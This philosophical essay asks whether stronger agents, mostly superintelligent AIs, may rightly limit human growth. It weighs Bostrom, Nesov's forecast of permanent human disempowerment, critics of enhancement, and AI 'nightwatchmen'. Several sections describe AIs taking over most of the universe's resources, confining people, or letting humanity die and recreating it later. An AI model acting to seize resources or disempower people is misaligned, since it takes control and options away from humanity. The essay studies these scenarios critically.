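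Another defence is that everyone who wants to go beyond the human range eventually leaves, so those who remain are the ones who like being human. In some of the novels, civilisations can "sublime", or leave ordinary reality for a state that humans can't comprehend. Yudkowsky rejected this defence because he considered subliming a late addition that makes the early books nonsensical. He asked why, if intelligence were so easy to increase, neither side in the Culture's great war increased its own.

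Banks gives the best defence in his notes, where he writes that nothing in the Culture is compulsory. Some people choose to live forever, and others have AIs take on their personalities. In earlier eras people connected themselves to machines or altered their genes drastically, and Banks treats the restraint of the present era as a long-lasting fashion. Instead of laws, the Culture has manners, which people enforce by not inviting offenders to parties.

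If so, Yudkowsky's first complaint is about what people in the Culture do, whereas the growth criterion concerns what they could do. By that standard, the Culture comes close to Open growth. But it's unclear whether someone who becomes an AI there has grown. Banks writes that such people "die happy feeling they continue to exist elsewhere", which sounds more like leaving a copy behind than growing. It is also suspicious that so many people prefer to stay within the human range, since they grew up in habitats that Minds run and may not have reached this preference independently.

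### Five ways to limit growth

A stronger agent could limit people's growth in at least five ways:

- Prohibition. The agent forbids people to enlarge their powers past some point, as the AIs do in Care.
- Scarce resources. It takes most of the matter and energy that minds need, as in Small share.
- Withheld knowledge. It doesn't tell people how to grow, or that they could. The ants in one of Conitzer's stories never learn that there are other planets.
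- Shaped desires. It raises or persuades people not to want more.
- Overshadowing. It does everything so much better than people that they see little point in growing.

People notice some of these limits more easily than others. Someone who breaks a law against large minds will find out that the law exists, but someone whose teachers never mentioned large minds may not know she is missing anything. A ruler who wanted a prohibition to last could also shape people's desires so that nobody tried to break it.

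The Culture contains mild versions of the less visible limits. Anyone may leave, but Banks explains that those who leave lose access to its technology. Contact, the branch that deals with other civilisations, also ensures that those who leave don't start with too great an advantage over the locals. The Culture encourages people who crave power to play elaborate games instead, some so absorbing that players can forget the real world exists.

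Overshadowing isn't strictly a growth ceiling, because it doesn't restrict anyone's powers. A girl whose sister is a famous violinist may give up practising, but nobody has stopped her from playing. A person in Open growth could keep growing forever and always have some larger mind above her. She might have good reason to mind her lower rank, but it wouldn't limit her growth.

### Bostrom on stagnation and foreclosure

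A ceiling on growth might be bad enough to count as a catastrophe for humanity as a whole. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, distinguishes four classes of existential catastrophe, only one of which is extinction:

| Class | What happens |
|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity. |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. |
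| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches it in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches it with good prospects but later ruins them permanently. |

Permanent stagnation means never reaching technological maturity, which is close to the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature. It could be a collapse without recovery, an endless cycle of collapse and recovery, or a plateau somewhat above the present level. Bostrom's example of a plateau is a stable global regime that blocks further technological change. He thinks something is more likely to disrupt such a pattern the longer the period we consider. This is less reassuring if a superintelligence enforces the regime's rules.

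Care isn't permanent stagnation in this sense, because its AIs can keep inventing things while the people stay as they are. It might be a flawed realization, where the flaw must be dismal, meaning that most of the achievable value never comes about, and irremediable, meaning that nobody can feasibly fix it later. But since Bostrom's definition covers all intelligent life from Earth, Care might count as a success if its AIs had wonderful lives.

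Bostrom also thinks that it needn't be a catastrophe, and might be very desirable, if our descendants change so much that they are no longer *Homo sapiens*. He adds that permanently ruling out such a change "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe". That claim would cover the bans in both Oversight and Care, whether humans or AIs enforced them. The "may" is important because losing posthuman lives is a catastrophe only if they would have been very good.

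Bostrom's general reason for keeping options open is that we don't know which futures would be best and may not yet be able to imagine them. He asks us to suppose that a perfectly reliable genie offers humanity any future it wants, and that everyone agrees on one. Even then, humanity would be in serious danger of choosing a future that only seemed best at the time. Many people today might well wish for Care, with its long and happy lives, and consider the limit on ability a minor drawback.

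This argument applies more to permanent limits than to temporary ones. According to Bostrom, a civilisation would need billions of years to acquire even 1% of the resources it could eventually reach, so he counts a delay of several million years as brief. It wouldn't be brief for a person who died before it ended, but a century-long ban is very different from a permanent one for humanity's long-term prospects.

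### Why a little care might go a long way

In Small share, nobody bans large minds, but people run out of material to build them. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* presents a future like this as a likely result of the current course of AI development. Nesov explains why people would be comfortable in it by looking at why animals do badly under humans. Factory-farmed animals suffer because people profit from them. Wild species die out because preserving them requires people to notice the danger, coordinate and put up with any damage the animals do. Neither reason would apply to a mature superintelligence. It would have no use for people, so it would gain nothing by treating them badly. Looking after them would also take little beyond the resources it had set aside for them.

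The AIs would still need some reason to keep people around. Nesov thinks that training on human writing, or partly successful attempts to give AIs good values, might be enough to provide one. He compares the AIs' attitude to ours toward a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which most people probably wouldn't want to die out if saving it were completely safe and took almost no resources. If the AIs could also keep their own values from drifting, this mild goodwill would last indefinitely.

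But AIs with only mild goodwill might not give people much room to grow. Technology eventually stops being scarce, because an invention can serve any number of people once someone has made it, but matter stays scarce. The speed of light limits how quickly anyone can collect it, and the expansion of the universe keeps carrying distant galaxies out of reach. Since minds need matter to run on, people with a small share would have to stop growing long before they reached the level of the strongest AIs. After the stars have burned out, these people might even have to shrink or cease to exist as their supplies ran down.

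In the comments, Nesov gave humanity perhaps a 2% chance of getting a significant part of the reachable universe, a 20% chance of extinction, and perhaps a 1% chance of a future that warps people against their own considered wishes. If these outcomes don't overlap, the remaining 77% or so is mostly permanent disempowerment. These numbers are his guesses and weren't calculated from a model. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* also treats the loss of human power as the default, but says people would be unlikely to survive it for long.

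### Objections to the comfortable forecast

One reader thought the forecast held only if the AIs' concern for people fell within a very narrow range. If they cared slightly less, they would use the resources for something else, and if they cared slightly more, they might share real power. Another reader cited Yudkowsky's analogy that leaving Earth enough sunlight would take about the same share of a superintelligence's wealth as a couple of dollars takes of a billionaire's, yet billionaires don't give each of us a couple of dollars. Nesov replied that billionaires face far more good causes than they can afford, whereas humanity as a whole would be an obvious cause that needed few of the AIs' resources. He conceded that this helps only if the AIs already care about people.

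Another objection was that intelligent beings might not always want more, since many human traditions value moderation. Someone answered that greedy AIs would outcompete moderate ones. Someone else noted that the heads of the largest companies are generally less ruthless than warlords, so greed doesn't always win. That may be because states and laws restrain these company heads. If AIs were under similar restraints, people's share might not need to be so small.

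A reader suggested that an AI in a hurry might turn all life on Earth into computers. Nesov answered that a sufficiently stingy superintelligence could let everyone die and recreate humanity later from genetic data and Internet archives. This would preserve what he calls the future of humanity, but nobody alive today. His forecast of a high quality of life is therefore for a civilisation that might not include anyone now living.

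He also expects the AIs to make humanity harmless, perhaps by denying people direct access to the physical world. He doesn't think this would require altering people's minds. But people without that access couldn't collect more matter, so his version of a small share would probably involve a prohibition as well.

### How far one star would go

A rough calculation illustrates how far a small share could fall short of the whole. Nesov cites an estimate that about 4 billion galaxies are within reach. If each contains 100 billion stars, there are 4 × 10²⁰ stars in total. If humanity got one of them, its resources would have to double about 68 times to equal the whole, because log₂ (4 × 10²⁰) is about 68.4.

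One star would still allow a great deal of growth. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and a human brain uses about 20. If eight billion people shared a star like the Sun equally, each would have about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ times as much power as a brain needs, which is enough for 51 doublings. Someone whose mind doubled in size every century would reach her limit after about 5,000 years. This assumes that the population doesn't grow and that the size of a mind depends only on its power supply.

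The loss looks much larger if we count years of life. Bostrom points out that for minds that run on computers, the amount of life available is proportional to the resources they control. By that measure, humanity would have 4 × 10²⁰ times as much life with all the stars as with one.

*Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* (2026) makes a similar point about inequality between people. It responds to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that its forecasters present as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario's epilogue, wealth from before AGI becomes permanent property rights over galaxies. The critic objects that the owner of one galaxy would have to die about 1,000 times sooner than the owner of a thousand. Unlike extra rooms in a mansion, which soon stop mattering to their owner, extra years of life may keep mattering.

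The more powerful agents could be human. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* considers a world where a few immortal trillionaires control most of the universe and even the poor may live like kings. It quotes a description of such a world as a richer but "unprecedentedly static" Norway, where only local ambitions are realistic.

Owning more stars doesn't necessarily allow a larger mind, however, because the parts of a mind have to communicate, and no signal travels faster than light. Light takes about four years to get from the Sun to the nearest star and about 100,000 years to cross our galaxy, so a mind that filled the galaxy would be less like one mind than like a civilisation whose members send each other letters. Nesov notes that a mind can avoid these delays by staying around one star, but that only so much matter will fit there. A mind willing to think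 very slowly could be larger.

The AIs' extra stars would therefore give them mostly more minds and longer lives. If the largest fast-thinking AI used about one star's worth of power, it would be only 33 doublings ahead of a person who had used up her equal share of a star split among eight billion people. If the AIs gave humanity about eight billion stars, one for each person, people could close that gap without any single mind having to spread across several stars.

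### When a limit is a wrong

Having too little isn't always an injustice. Three villages might have the same poor harvest for different reasons. The first is in a dry valley. The second had plenty of water until a landowner upstream diverted the river to fill his ornamental lakes. The third has agreed with its neighbours to ration water until a drought ends. All the villagers are equally hungry, but only the landowner has clearly wronged anyone. We can judge limits on growth in the same way, by asking who set them, for whose sake, and whether the people under them can contest or reverse them.

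When another agent limits people's growth, it owes them a justification. Nature doesn't wrong anyone, and people who limit themselves have little to complain about. An agent can set a limit without forbidding anything. The landowner never told the villagers not to drink, and the AIs in Small share could limit people's growth by taking nearly everything first.

It also matters how the AIs acquired their share. A commenter on *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* distinguishes violent takeovers from peaceful ones and thinks it would be good if AIs gained legal rights and people hired them to run society "fair and square". In a peaceful takeover, people might sell the AIs their claims to distant galaxies at a price they were happy with. But their great-grandchildren, who would live with the result for much longer, would not have agreed to the sale.

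*Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* argues that nobody should be able to sell the resources that determine how long they can live, just as nobody can sell themselves into slavery. It cites what happened after the Soviet Union collapsed, when ordinary Russians received shares in state companies. Many sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled most of the wealth.

A small share could also be fair. If AIs have interests that matter morally, they have some claim to resources too, and if humans were a thousandth of all minds, a thousandth of the resources would be an equal share. But AIs can copy themselves very easily, so a rule that gave every new copy an equal share would let them claim as much as they liked. One reader raised the same problem about people who might clone themselves to get more galaxies.

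Even a limit that a stronger agent imposes may be justified if it protects others. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that every spacecraft sent to settle another star should carry a superintelligence strong enough to overpower everyone in the new colony. It would use this power only to prevent a short list of harms, such as seizing other people's resources, destroying the universe or creating suffering on an astronomical scale. Punishing these crimes afterwards wouldn't work, because the news could take millions of years to reach the next galaxy. The settlers would govern themselves in everything else, and could grow as much as they liked provided they didn't use their new powers for anything on the list.

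Forethought also wants people to be able to vote to change the list, and suggests that the nightwatchmen might switch themselves off once galaxies are too far apart to affect one another. It acknowledges that the plan could lock in a bad set of rules, and would probably oppose it without strong guarantees that the AIs would enforce nothing beyond the list.

A limit on growth is unusually hard to contest because it can keep people from becoming able to judge the reasons for it. If the AIs in Care said that much larger minds always go mad, people of ordinary ability might have no way to check. The AIs could let a few volunteers exceed the limit for a while and report back. Everyone else would still have to decide whether to trust the volunteers, but they would have better evidence than the AIs' word.

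This test differs from Pettit's test for domination. On Pettit's test, an AI that could stop people from growing whenever it liked would dominate them even if it never used that power, whereas this test counts a limit as wrongful only if it actually takes something away from them.

### Applying the test to Care and Small share

The limit in Care does badly on this test. The AIs set it, and people cannot repeal it. If it exists for people's own good, it has to be good even for the mathematician who longs to understand more, which is hard to believe. If it exists for safety, it is far too broad, because it stops the cellist as firmly as the weapons designer.

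The AIs could reply that any sufficiently capable mind is dangerous, since a brilliant cellist might later take up weapons design. This could justify preventing anyone from becoming too powerful to supervise. But Care's limit is roughly the best present human ability, and a superintelligence could presumably supervise people somewhat cleverer than that.

Whether the limit in Small share is wrongful depends on how the AIs came to control the other stars. If they seized the stars merely because they could, they are like the landowner. If they hold the stars under a fair agreement among many minds with real interests, people are more like the villagers who ration water, except that their rationing will never end.

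The limit in Care is easier to reverse than the one in Small share. The AIs in Care could lift the ban whenever they chose, and people would have lost only time. In Small share, the AIs can't return energy they have already used. Nesov also expects the expansion of the universe to put another galaxy out of reach every few years, so even AIs that wanted to make amends could eventually have little left to offer. That might take a very long time, though. Bostrom suggests that saving energy until the universe is older and colder may be most efficient, in which case the AIs could hold large unused reserves for most of the universe's history.

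A small share would be much easier to defend if people could get more later. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* proposes allocating only the space within 1,000 light-years now and leaving each shell beyond it to some later competition or civic process. It credits the scenario's supplement with a similar idea, which is to distribute 10% of resources now, 10% after a century and 10% after a millennium. Forethought likewise recommends delaying decisions about who governs space. If humanity started with one star and could expect more after a thousand years, the small share would hardly restrict growth in the meantime, since someone who doubled her mind every century would by then have used only about 10 of her 51 doublings.

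Even without that chance, Small share leaves far more room to grow than Care does. A person in Care can never go much beyond the best human minds of today, while in Small share she might pass them within a century or two and keep growing for thousands of years. If she cared only about growth, she should choose Small share even if its AIs had stolen all the other stars.

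## Should people want to outgrow human limits?

Perhaps nobody should care only about growth. Even if people could grow far beyond the human range safely, cheaply and without hurting anyone else, it might still be bad for them. A person might change so much that the growth no longer benefited them, or they might lose things that only limited beings can have.

### Who benefits if everything changes?

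Someone who becomes posthuman can keep her memories and goals, at least at first, unlike Bostrom's man who turns into Haydn. But if she keeps changing for centuries, she might end up with different tastes, beliefs and loves. It's unclear whether the result would be good for the woman she was at the start.

Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that two psychological relations matter more here than strict identity. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention. It comes in degrees, and Parfit calls it strong if a person keeps at least half as many links as people normally keep from one day to the next. Psychological continuity is an unbroken chain of strong connections. A woman of ninety may have few direct links to herself at six, but she is continuous with that child because she changed only a little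 each day.

A woman who lost a tenth of her remaining links to her earlier self every decade would keep about 12% of them after 200 years (0.9²⁰) and about 0.5% after 500. If an operation removed 88% of another woman's links in one night, she would be about as connected to her earlier self the next morning as the first woman would be after 200 years, but the first woman's chain of links would be unbroken. Changing slowly protects continuity, but connectedness still fades. Since Parfit thought both relations matter, gradual growth is better than a sudden leap but still loses something that matters.

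Walter Glannon relies on connectedness alone. He argues that a life of 200 years or more would be undesirable, because a person's memories and plans couldn't reach that far. Bostrom replies that some projects could take centuries and that people could enhance their memories. He adds that by Glannon's reasoning it would be undesirable for a small child to grow up, since adults don't remember being toddlers and toddlers have no plans for their forties.

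The reply about memory makes identity a poor reason to prefer Care. People in Care live for centuries with memories no better than the best human ones today, so they might forget more of their early lives than people in Open growth, who could enlarge their memories. But a better memory doesn't preserve what someone values, since a woman could remember every day of her marriage and no longer care about her husband.

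Bostrom therefore asks for more than small steps that the person freely chooses. A person is most clearly still herself if her new abilities add to old ones that she still sometimes uses, if she keeps her memories and many of her basic desires and friends, and if the change makes sense as part of her life story. Bostrom doesn't think she has to meet every condition fully, because we shouldn't hold technological change to a stricter standard than emigration or religious conversion. That is a fairly low standard, since some converts never speak to their families again. Keeping her friends also depends on whether they want to stay friends with her.

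According to Bostrom, if people normally matured into posthumans, we would see failing to do so as a misfortune, just as we do when a child fails to develop adult abilities. He is probably right, but a child has few settled attachments to lose, whereas a woman of fifty may have a marriage, a trade and opinions she has defended for decades. Growing up shows that a person can benefit from a profound change, but that doesn't mean she would benefit from becoming posthuman.

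### Does the human good depend on being human?

A clover wouldn't be better off as a rhododendron, and some critics think that people, too, can do well only as the kind of being they are. Bostrom answers that plants have interests only in a metaphorical sense, while a person's good depends partly on what she cares about. Being human gives her reasons to do some things, such as sleep, but only while she needs to. It doesn't give her a reason to refuse a change that would stop her from ever getting tired.

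In *Human Nature and Aspiring the Divine*, Malanowski and Baima (2022) try to resolve a dilemma posed by the philosopher Susan Levin. If posthumans had more of the virtue and reason that people already value, they would just be better humans, and modest enhancement might be enough. If they were something truly different, it would be hard to see why their lives should appeal to us.

Malanowski and Baima reply that a being can be partly one thing and partly another. A novice bodybuilder shares some habits with a couch potato and some with a champion. To become a champion, he has to give up snacking, but he builds on his existing dedication. Similarly, people could become posthuman by developing their capacity for reason and removing the biological limits that interfere with it. The comparison fits reason, which people already have and could have more of, better than it fits a sense that no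 human has ever had.

The ambition to outgrow human limits is old. Aristotle rejected the advice that mortals should think mortal thoughts, and urged people to become as much like the gods as they could. Murphy (2024), in *Theology as Anthropology, Anthropology as Theology*, argues that this wish is an inescapable part of the human condition, as common among atheists as among believers. If so, telling people to stay human won't make them stop wanting to be more. Bostrom doubts that people are so ambitious by nature, since they have resisted many great inventions. He adds that even if the ambition were natural, that wouldn't make it good, because human nature also contains much that nobody should respect.

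### Odysseus and Calypso

Nussbaum defends human limits in her essay *Transcending Humanity* (1990). She starts with Homer's Odysseus, whom the nymph Calypso keeps on her island for seven years. Calypso offers to make him immortal and ageless if he stays. He admits that his wife, Penelope, is less beautiful and will grow old, but he chooses to go home.

Nussbaum thinks some of the best things in human life depend on its limits. First Things' *Moral Luck and the Fragility of the Good Life* quotes her earlier claim that there is "no courage without the risk of death or of serious damage". She also thinks loving someone despite love's instability has a beauty that a completely secure love would lack. Homer's gods can't die for one another, and a parent with nothing to protect a child from would have less to give. Immortality might therefore offer Odysseus a different kind of life without improving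 his own.

She doesn't want people to stop improving. According to *Ascent and descent* (2010), she calls her ideal "transcending by descent", which means going more deeply into human life instead of rising above it. A man might become more patient with his father, or notice more of what his wife feels, which is very different from no longer needing either of them. These changes are also self-directed growth, since they enlarge his emotional powers, and Care would allow all of them.

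Odysseus's choice is a poor test of whether immortality is worth having, though. Public Discourse (2020) points out that Calypso's island is far from any city and that he sleeps beside her against his will. He is turning down a kind of prison as well as endless life. In a fair test, Calypso would offer immortality in Ithaca to him, Penelope and his friends, and it is much less obvious that he should refuse that.

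Posthumans could also have much of what Nussbaum values. *Vulnerable Cyborgs* argues that they would remain vulnerable, though in different ways. A woman with a memory the size of a library could still lose a friend, and might grieve more after 900 years of friendship. According to Times Higher Education's *This Life*, a book by Martin Hägglund extends the case for Odysseus's choice by arguing that only a life with loss and death in it can have meaning. But everyone in the test futures eventually dies, because the energy that any mind needs runs out.

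Nussbaum's argument therefore counts more against becoming invulnerable than against becoming more capable. It might even count against Care, whose AIs could protect people so thoroughly that nobody would need courage.

It's also hard to say how much danger a good life needs. Vaccines have removed many occasions for bravery, and few people want those occasions back. Bailey quotes the philosopher Michael Sandel, a critic of enhancement, asking whether conditions for the virtues are "just about right" at an average lifespan of 78 years. Levin thinks transhumanists go wrong in the other direction. *Transhumanism Is Dangerously Unradical* (Levin, 2024) lists the rejection of human vulnerability among the central features of their arguments. That is a fair criticism of anyone who treats every form of need as a defect.

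### Agar's case for moderate enhancement

The philosopher Nicholas Agar objects to great increases in ability as well as to very long lives. In *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he supports moderate enhancement, which improves people to levels within or close to what is now possible for humans, but rejects radical enhancement, which goes far beyond those levels. According to Blackford's *Destiny and Desire* (2021), Agar's benchmarks include Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's speed and Jeanne Calment's lifespan of 122 years. Care's limit on ability is close to Agar's.

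Agar's view, which he calls species relativism, is that members of one species can properly value experiences that would have no value for members of another. So he judges an enhancement by human standards, and not simply by how much it increases an ability. Cheetah legs would make a runner much faster, but by human standards her races might be worth less than Usain Bolt's, just as few people admire a motorcycle for outrunning a man.

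Agar also predicts that people who stopped ageing would become terrified of accidents, because they would have far more life to lose. The longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey, who wants to end ageing, expects this too, and admits he is afraid of driving. Agar also worries that very long lives would weaken people's attachment to the people and causes they now love.

Blackford finds the prediction about fear speculative and suspects that de Grey's dislike of driving is a personal quirk. He has a similar doubt about the philosopher Bernard Williams's claim that immortality would eventually become unbearably dull. He notes that Nussbaum, although she defended mortality, also suggested that Williams's fear of boredom might reflect his own temperament.

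Blackford's more important reply is that human values don't have to include staying human. People in many societies may dislike their limits and want longer lives. Agar accepts that people want such things but warns, probably rightly, that pursuing them might promote some human values at the expense of others. A man who gained a brilliant mind and lost interest in his children might have made a bad bargain by any ordinary standard. But people value these things differently, so the risk is a better reason for making sure each person can stop than for setting one limit for everyone.

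Unfortunately, someone's idea of where to stop may change as she grows. The man might see nothing wrong with his bargain afterwards.

### Choosing a change that changes the chooser

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul asks how anyone can rationally choose such a change. A transformative experience teaches a person something she can learn only by having it, and also changes the standards by which she judges it. Before having her first child, for example, a woman can't fully know what motherhood will be like for her. If she is glad afterwards, it may be partly because motherhood has changed what she cares about.

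Suppose a woman now rates her present life at 7 out of 10 and a posthuman life at 3. After becoming posthuman, she would rate her old life at 2 and her new one at 9. Each version of her prefers the life she has. A superintelligence might predict all four ratings, which would help with the first half of Paul's problem. But it still wouldn't tell her whether to go by her present ratings or her future ones, because the two sets don't disagree about any fact she could look up.

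Paul suggests that a person can instead ask whether she wants to discover what she would become. This can make the choice to enlarge her mind reasonable, but it makes her growth less self-directed, because she starts the change without choosing much of its direction.

Blackford uses the philosopher Agnes Callard's distinction between aspiration and adventure to make a similar point. A medical student aspires to become a doctor, and she has seen what doctors do and value. A young American who goes to Europe to "find herself" is having an adventure. The first people to enhance themselves radically would be adventurers, because they would have no role models. Later generations in Open growth could learn from their predecessors.

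Blackford thinks people manage smaller transformations because their present values already include some openness to new values. Children, for example, want to become adults even though they sense that their priorities will change. He recommends approaching radical enhancement through moderate enhancements, stopping along the way to decide whether to continue.

A person could direct each step of her growth without directing its overall course. Each version of her could approve of the next, yet the first might have been horrified by the hundredth. This can happen in an ordinary life too, since a girl of ten doesn't decide what she will care about at sixty. "Self-directed" should therefore mean that the person directs her growth at every stage, even if her first self didn't choose the outcome. Growth that is self-directed in this sense can still abandon everything she originally wanted from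 it.

### Gifts, authorship and dignity

Some critics of enhancement are mainly concerned about one person designing another. Jürgen Habermas worries that people who knew their parents had chosen their genes might feel less free to shape their own lives, and less equal to the people who designed them. Hans Jonas objects to the power of planners over descendants who can't defend themselves.

*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) replies that a child whose parents chose her genes has as much choice in life as one who got hers by chance, and more if the genes give her extra talents. It adds that similar predictions in the 1970s of psychological harm to children conceived by in vitro fertilisation were entirely wrong. Descendants who disliked their enhancements would probably have the technology to undo them.

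Whoever is right about children, these arguments don't apply to most adults who alter themselves, because the person who chooses the change is also the one who lives with it. They do apply when a change is so abrupt that hardly any psychological links survive it, because the earlier person is then choosing for someone close to a stranger, much as a parent does. That is another reason to grow gradually. The arguments would also apply to AIs that designed people's children or raised them never to want more.

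Sandel thinks enhancement expresses a drive for mastery that fails to appreciate life as a gift. His objection is partly about parents. A father who has designed his daughter might find it harder to accept her as she is. The objection can also apply to adults, since someone who keeps improving herself may never learn to accept herself. Bostrom answers that even if a wish to become posthuman reveals a flaw in someone's character, being posthuman could still be good for her. Blackford adds that people can be dissatisfied with parts of human nature, such as violent aggression, without hating humanity. Similarly, few of us think a man must despise himself to take up the violin. Sandel's warning seems useful for people who would be unhappy with any version of themselves, but they could heed it without anyone forbidding them to change.

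The bioethicist Leon Kass also objects to adults altering themselves. He argues that turning a man into a cockroach would be dehumanising, and that trying to turn him into more than a man might be as well. He expects complete mastery of human nature to end in the drugged contentment of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. But as Bostrom points out, the rulers in that novel deliberately stunt people's minds and discourage them from thinking for themselves. Its citizens are less capable than we are, so they are poor evidence about posthumans. Their society looks more like what Care could become if its AIs decided that human ability was still too high.

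Kass also thinks there can be wisdom in disgust. In *Is Transhumanism the Most Dangerous Idea in the World?*, Stefan Sorgner answers that people can react just as strongly in favour of altering the body, as he does to vaccines and anaesthetics. People may sometimes feel disgust at a real wrong before anyone can explain it, but the rest of us can't tell that disgust from prejudice until someone explains what is wrong.

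Francis Fukuyama thinks people share a mysterious essential quality, "Factor X", that gives them all a higher moral status than the rest of nature. He fears that giving up this idea would endanger equality. Bostrom distinguishes dignity as the right to a basic level of respect from dignity as a kind of excellence that some people have more of than others. Posthumans could have both. He notes that Western societies have extended full moral status to women, to people of other races and to men without property, without taking it away from anyone else. This shows that people needn't lose their own dignity by growing, but not whether they would still respect those who hadn't grown.

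### Declining to grow, alone and together

After considering all this, someone might decide to stay as she is. Bostrom accepts that becoming posthuman could be bad for a person who has a firm and well-considered wish not to. If we judged futures by how much people actually grew, her decision would make the world worse, and a government that wanted a better world would have a reason to push her to change. The growth criterion avoids this because it counts her opportunity to grow, whether or not she uses it. Bostrom makes a similar point about lifespan. Someone who doubts that she would want to live past 80 could still want the capacity for a much longer life, since she wouldn't have to use it.

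People can also choose as a group not to outgrow human limits. The residents of a valley might agree that anyone who wants to enlarge their mind must leave. Each of them still has the opportunity to grow, and the criterion can accept such a community if those born there know what lies outside and can take enough with them to start again. In a 1929 passage that Blackford quotes, the scientist J. D. Bernal imagined humanity splitting in roughly this way, with one part developing "a fully balanced humanity" and the other groping "unsteadily beyond it".

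In Oversight, however, the limit covers everyone, so there is nowhere else to go. Its supporters may still have a good reason to want it, since they might value a world in which people remain one kind, able to understand, argue with and marry one another. That requires nearly everyone to accept the limit, just as a language survives only if enough people keep speaking it. The beekeeper in Open growth can choose to stay human, but her choice alone can't give her a shared human world. The growth criterion gives no weight to that loss, so it isn't neutral between people who want to grow and people who want nobody to.

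Open growth can still be fairer than the ban in Oversight. People who prefer human company can live together in Open growth, even if their community is smaller and less secure than they would like, whereas a mathematician in Oversight who wants a larger mind has no way to get one. Jonas's complaint about planners and their descendants also applies to the people who passed the ban. Blackford notes that if our ancestors could have foreseen how sexual morality would change, they might have prevented changes that most of us now welcome.

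The growth criterion is hardest to defend if the ban isn't permanent. Suppose each generation in Oversight votes on the ban again, with honest information about what larger minds are like, and everyone votes to keep it. Nobody has manipulated them, and they would repeal the ban if they changed their minds. The criterion still ranks their world below an identical one with no ban. Yet they have lost very little, and it's hard to see why we should respect their decision less than the beekeeper's. But if even one of them wanted to grow, the others would be deciding for her as well as for themselves.

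## When everyone can grow: safety, inequality and shared resources

Some voters in Oversight might keep the ban on enhancement because they like being human. Others might want larger minds themselves but fear what their neighbours would do with such minds. A person's growth can be good for her but leave everyone else with less safety, influence or energy.

### The first to grow

Yudkowsky wanted to keep conscious superintelligences out of people's way until people had grown up. In the comments on *Amputation of Destiny*, one reader predicted that someone would immediately want to become a Mind, and thought his plan moved the problem only "a very short distance". If people are allowed to grow, the first mind to overshadow everyone else will be a person.

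Small differences in how fast people grow soon become enormous differences in ability. Suppose one woman's abilities double every year and everyone else's double every ten years. After thirty years, the others are 8 times as capable as they were, and she is about a billion times as capable as she was. Even if everyone grew at her pace, someone who started ten years earlier would always be 1,024 times as capable as the rest. Someone that far ahead could cause trouble without malice, by finishing whatever other people were trying to do before they got far with it.

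Yudkowsky's answer was to separate the fastest growers from everyone else or slow down their minds. A pace limit like this restricts how fast people grow, while a growth ceiling restricts how far. If the law allowed one doubling a century, someone with an equal share of a star like the Sun would need 5,100 years for her 51 doublings instead of, say, 51 years. She would still reach the same final size if she lived long enough, but for someone who died at ninety, the law would act as a growth ceiling.

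A limit based on what other people do can also become permanent. Suppose nobody may have a mind more than ten times the size of the median one. If most people are as content as the beekeeper, the median never rises, and the ambitious can never exceed ten times today's median. A limit that rises on a fixed schedule avoids this, but it only gives the beekeeper longer to get used to her neighbours' growth before they leave her far behind.

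Pace limits also make growth less self-directed, because choosing the pace is part of directing it. Slowing down a fast grower's mind would let her keep her own pace as she experiences it, but her friends might live through a century while she experienced ten years. One reader compared this to skipping a thousand years of human life on the way to becoming a Mind. The fast grower would at least have a choice if the law also let her run her mind at full speed and grow more slowly.

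A limit on the pace of growth is therefore easier to justify than a ceiling, particularly if it gives other people time to start growing. But someone has to enforce the limit against people who might otherwise outgrow the enforcer.

### If anyone can become dangerous

Even if nobody got ahead of anyone else, everyone would become more powerful. This could be disastrous, even if almost everyone were decent. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

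Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from some glass, a metal object and a battery. A real one requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce. In the imagined history, governments could have closed physics departments, but the secret would have leaked or someone else would have discovered it. They could have banned glass, but pieces would have remained everywhere. Sooner or later people would have destroyed cities for money or revenge, or just to see what happened.

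Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably prevent crimes that nearly everyone condemns, the world has no reliable way to solve global problems, and people have very varied motives. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

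People's motives vary, and some people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He finds it plausible that this group contains more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 of the eight billion people alive. Improving people's motives would help little, because one such person is enough if the technology is sufficiently destructive. Bostrom suggests that halving the group might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10%.

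Bostrom writes about inventions, but someone whose mind had grown enough could invent the weapon herself. Other people would have grown too, and could work on defences. That helps only if defence is about as easy as attack, and Bostrom notes that it may never be possible to protect against nuclear weapons. Growth might also make people wiser and kinder. But people who direct their own growth may choose not to become kinder, and forcing them to would take that choice away.

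Bostrom's general solution is policing that can stop any individual, combined with global governance that can stop any state. He describes an extreme version in which everyone wears cameras and microphones around their neck, and AI programs analyze the recordings and flag anything suspicious to human officers. If this system cost $140 per person per year, it would take less than 1% of world output. He acknowledges that the system could help despots stay in power or let an intolerant majority impose its views, and he doesn't judge whether the benefits outweigh the dangers.

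Open growth therefore seems to need a peacekeeper. Authority matters again as a means to growth, since someone must have the final say about violence if everyone else is to grow safely. The peacekeeper need not be human, and unenhanced humans would struggle to police minds far larger than their own. Its powers can also be limited. On Bostrom's argument, it has to suppress only things that a very large majority strongly condemns, which would include making plagues but not having an enormous memory.

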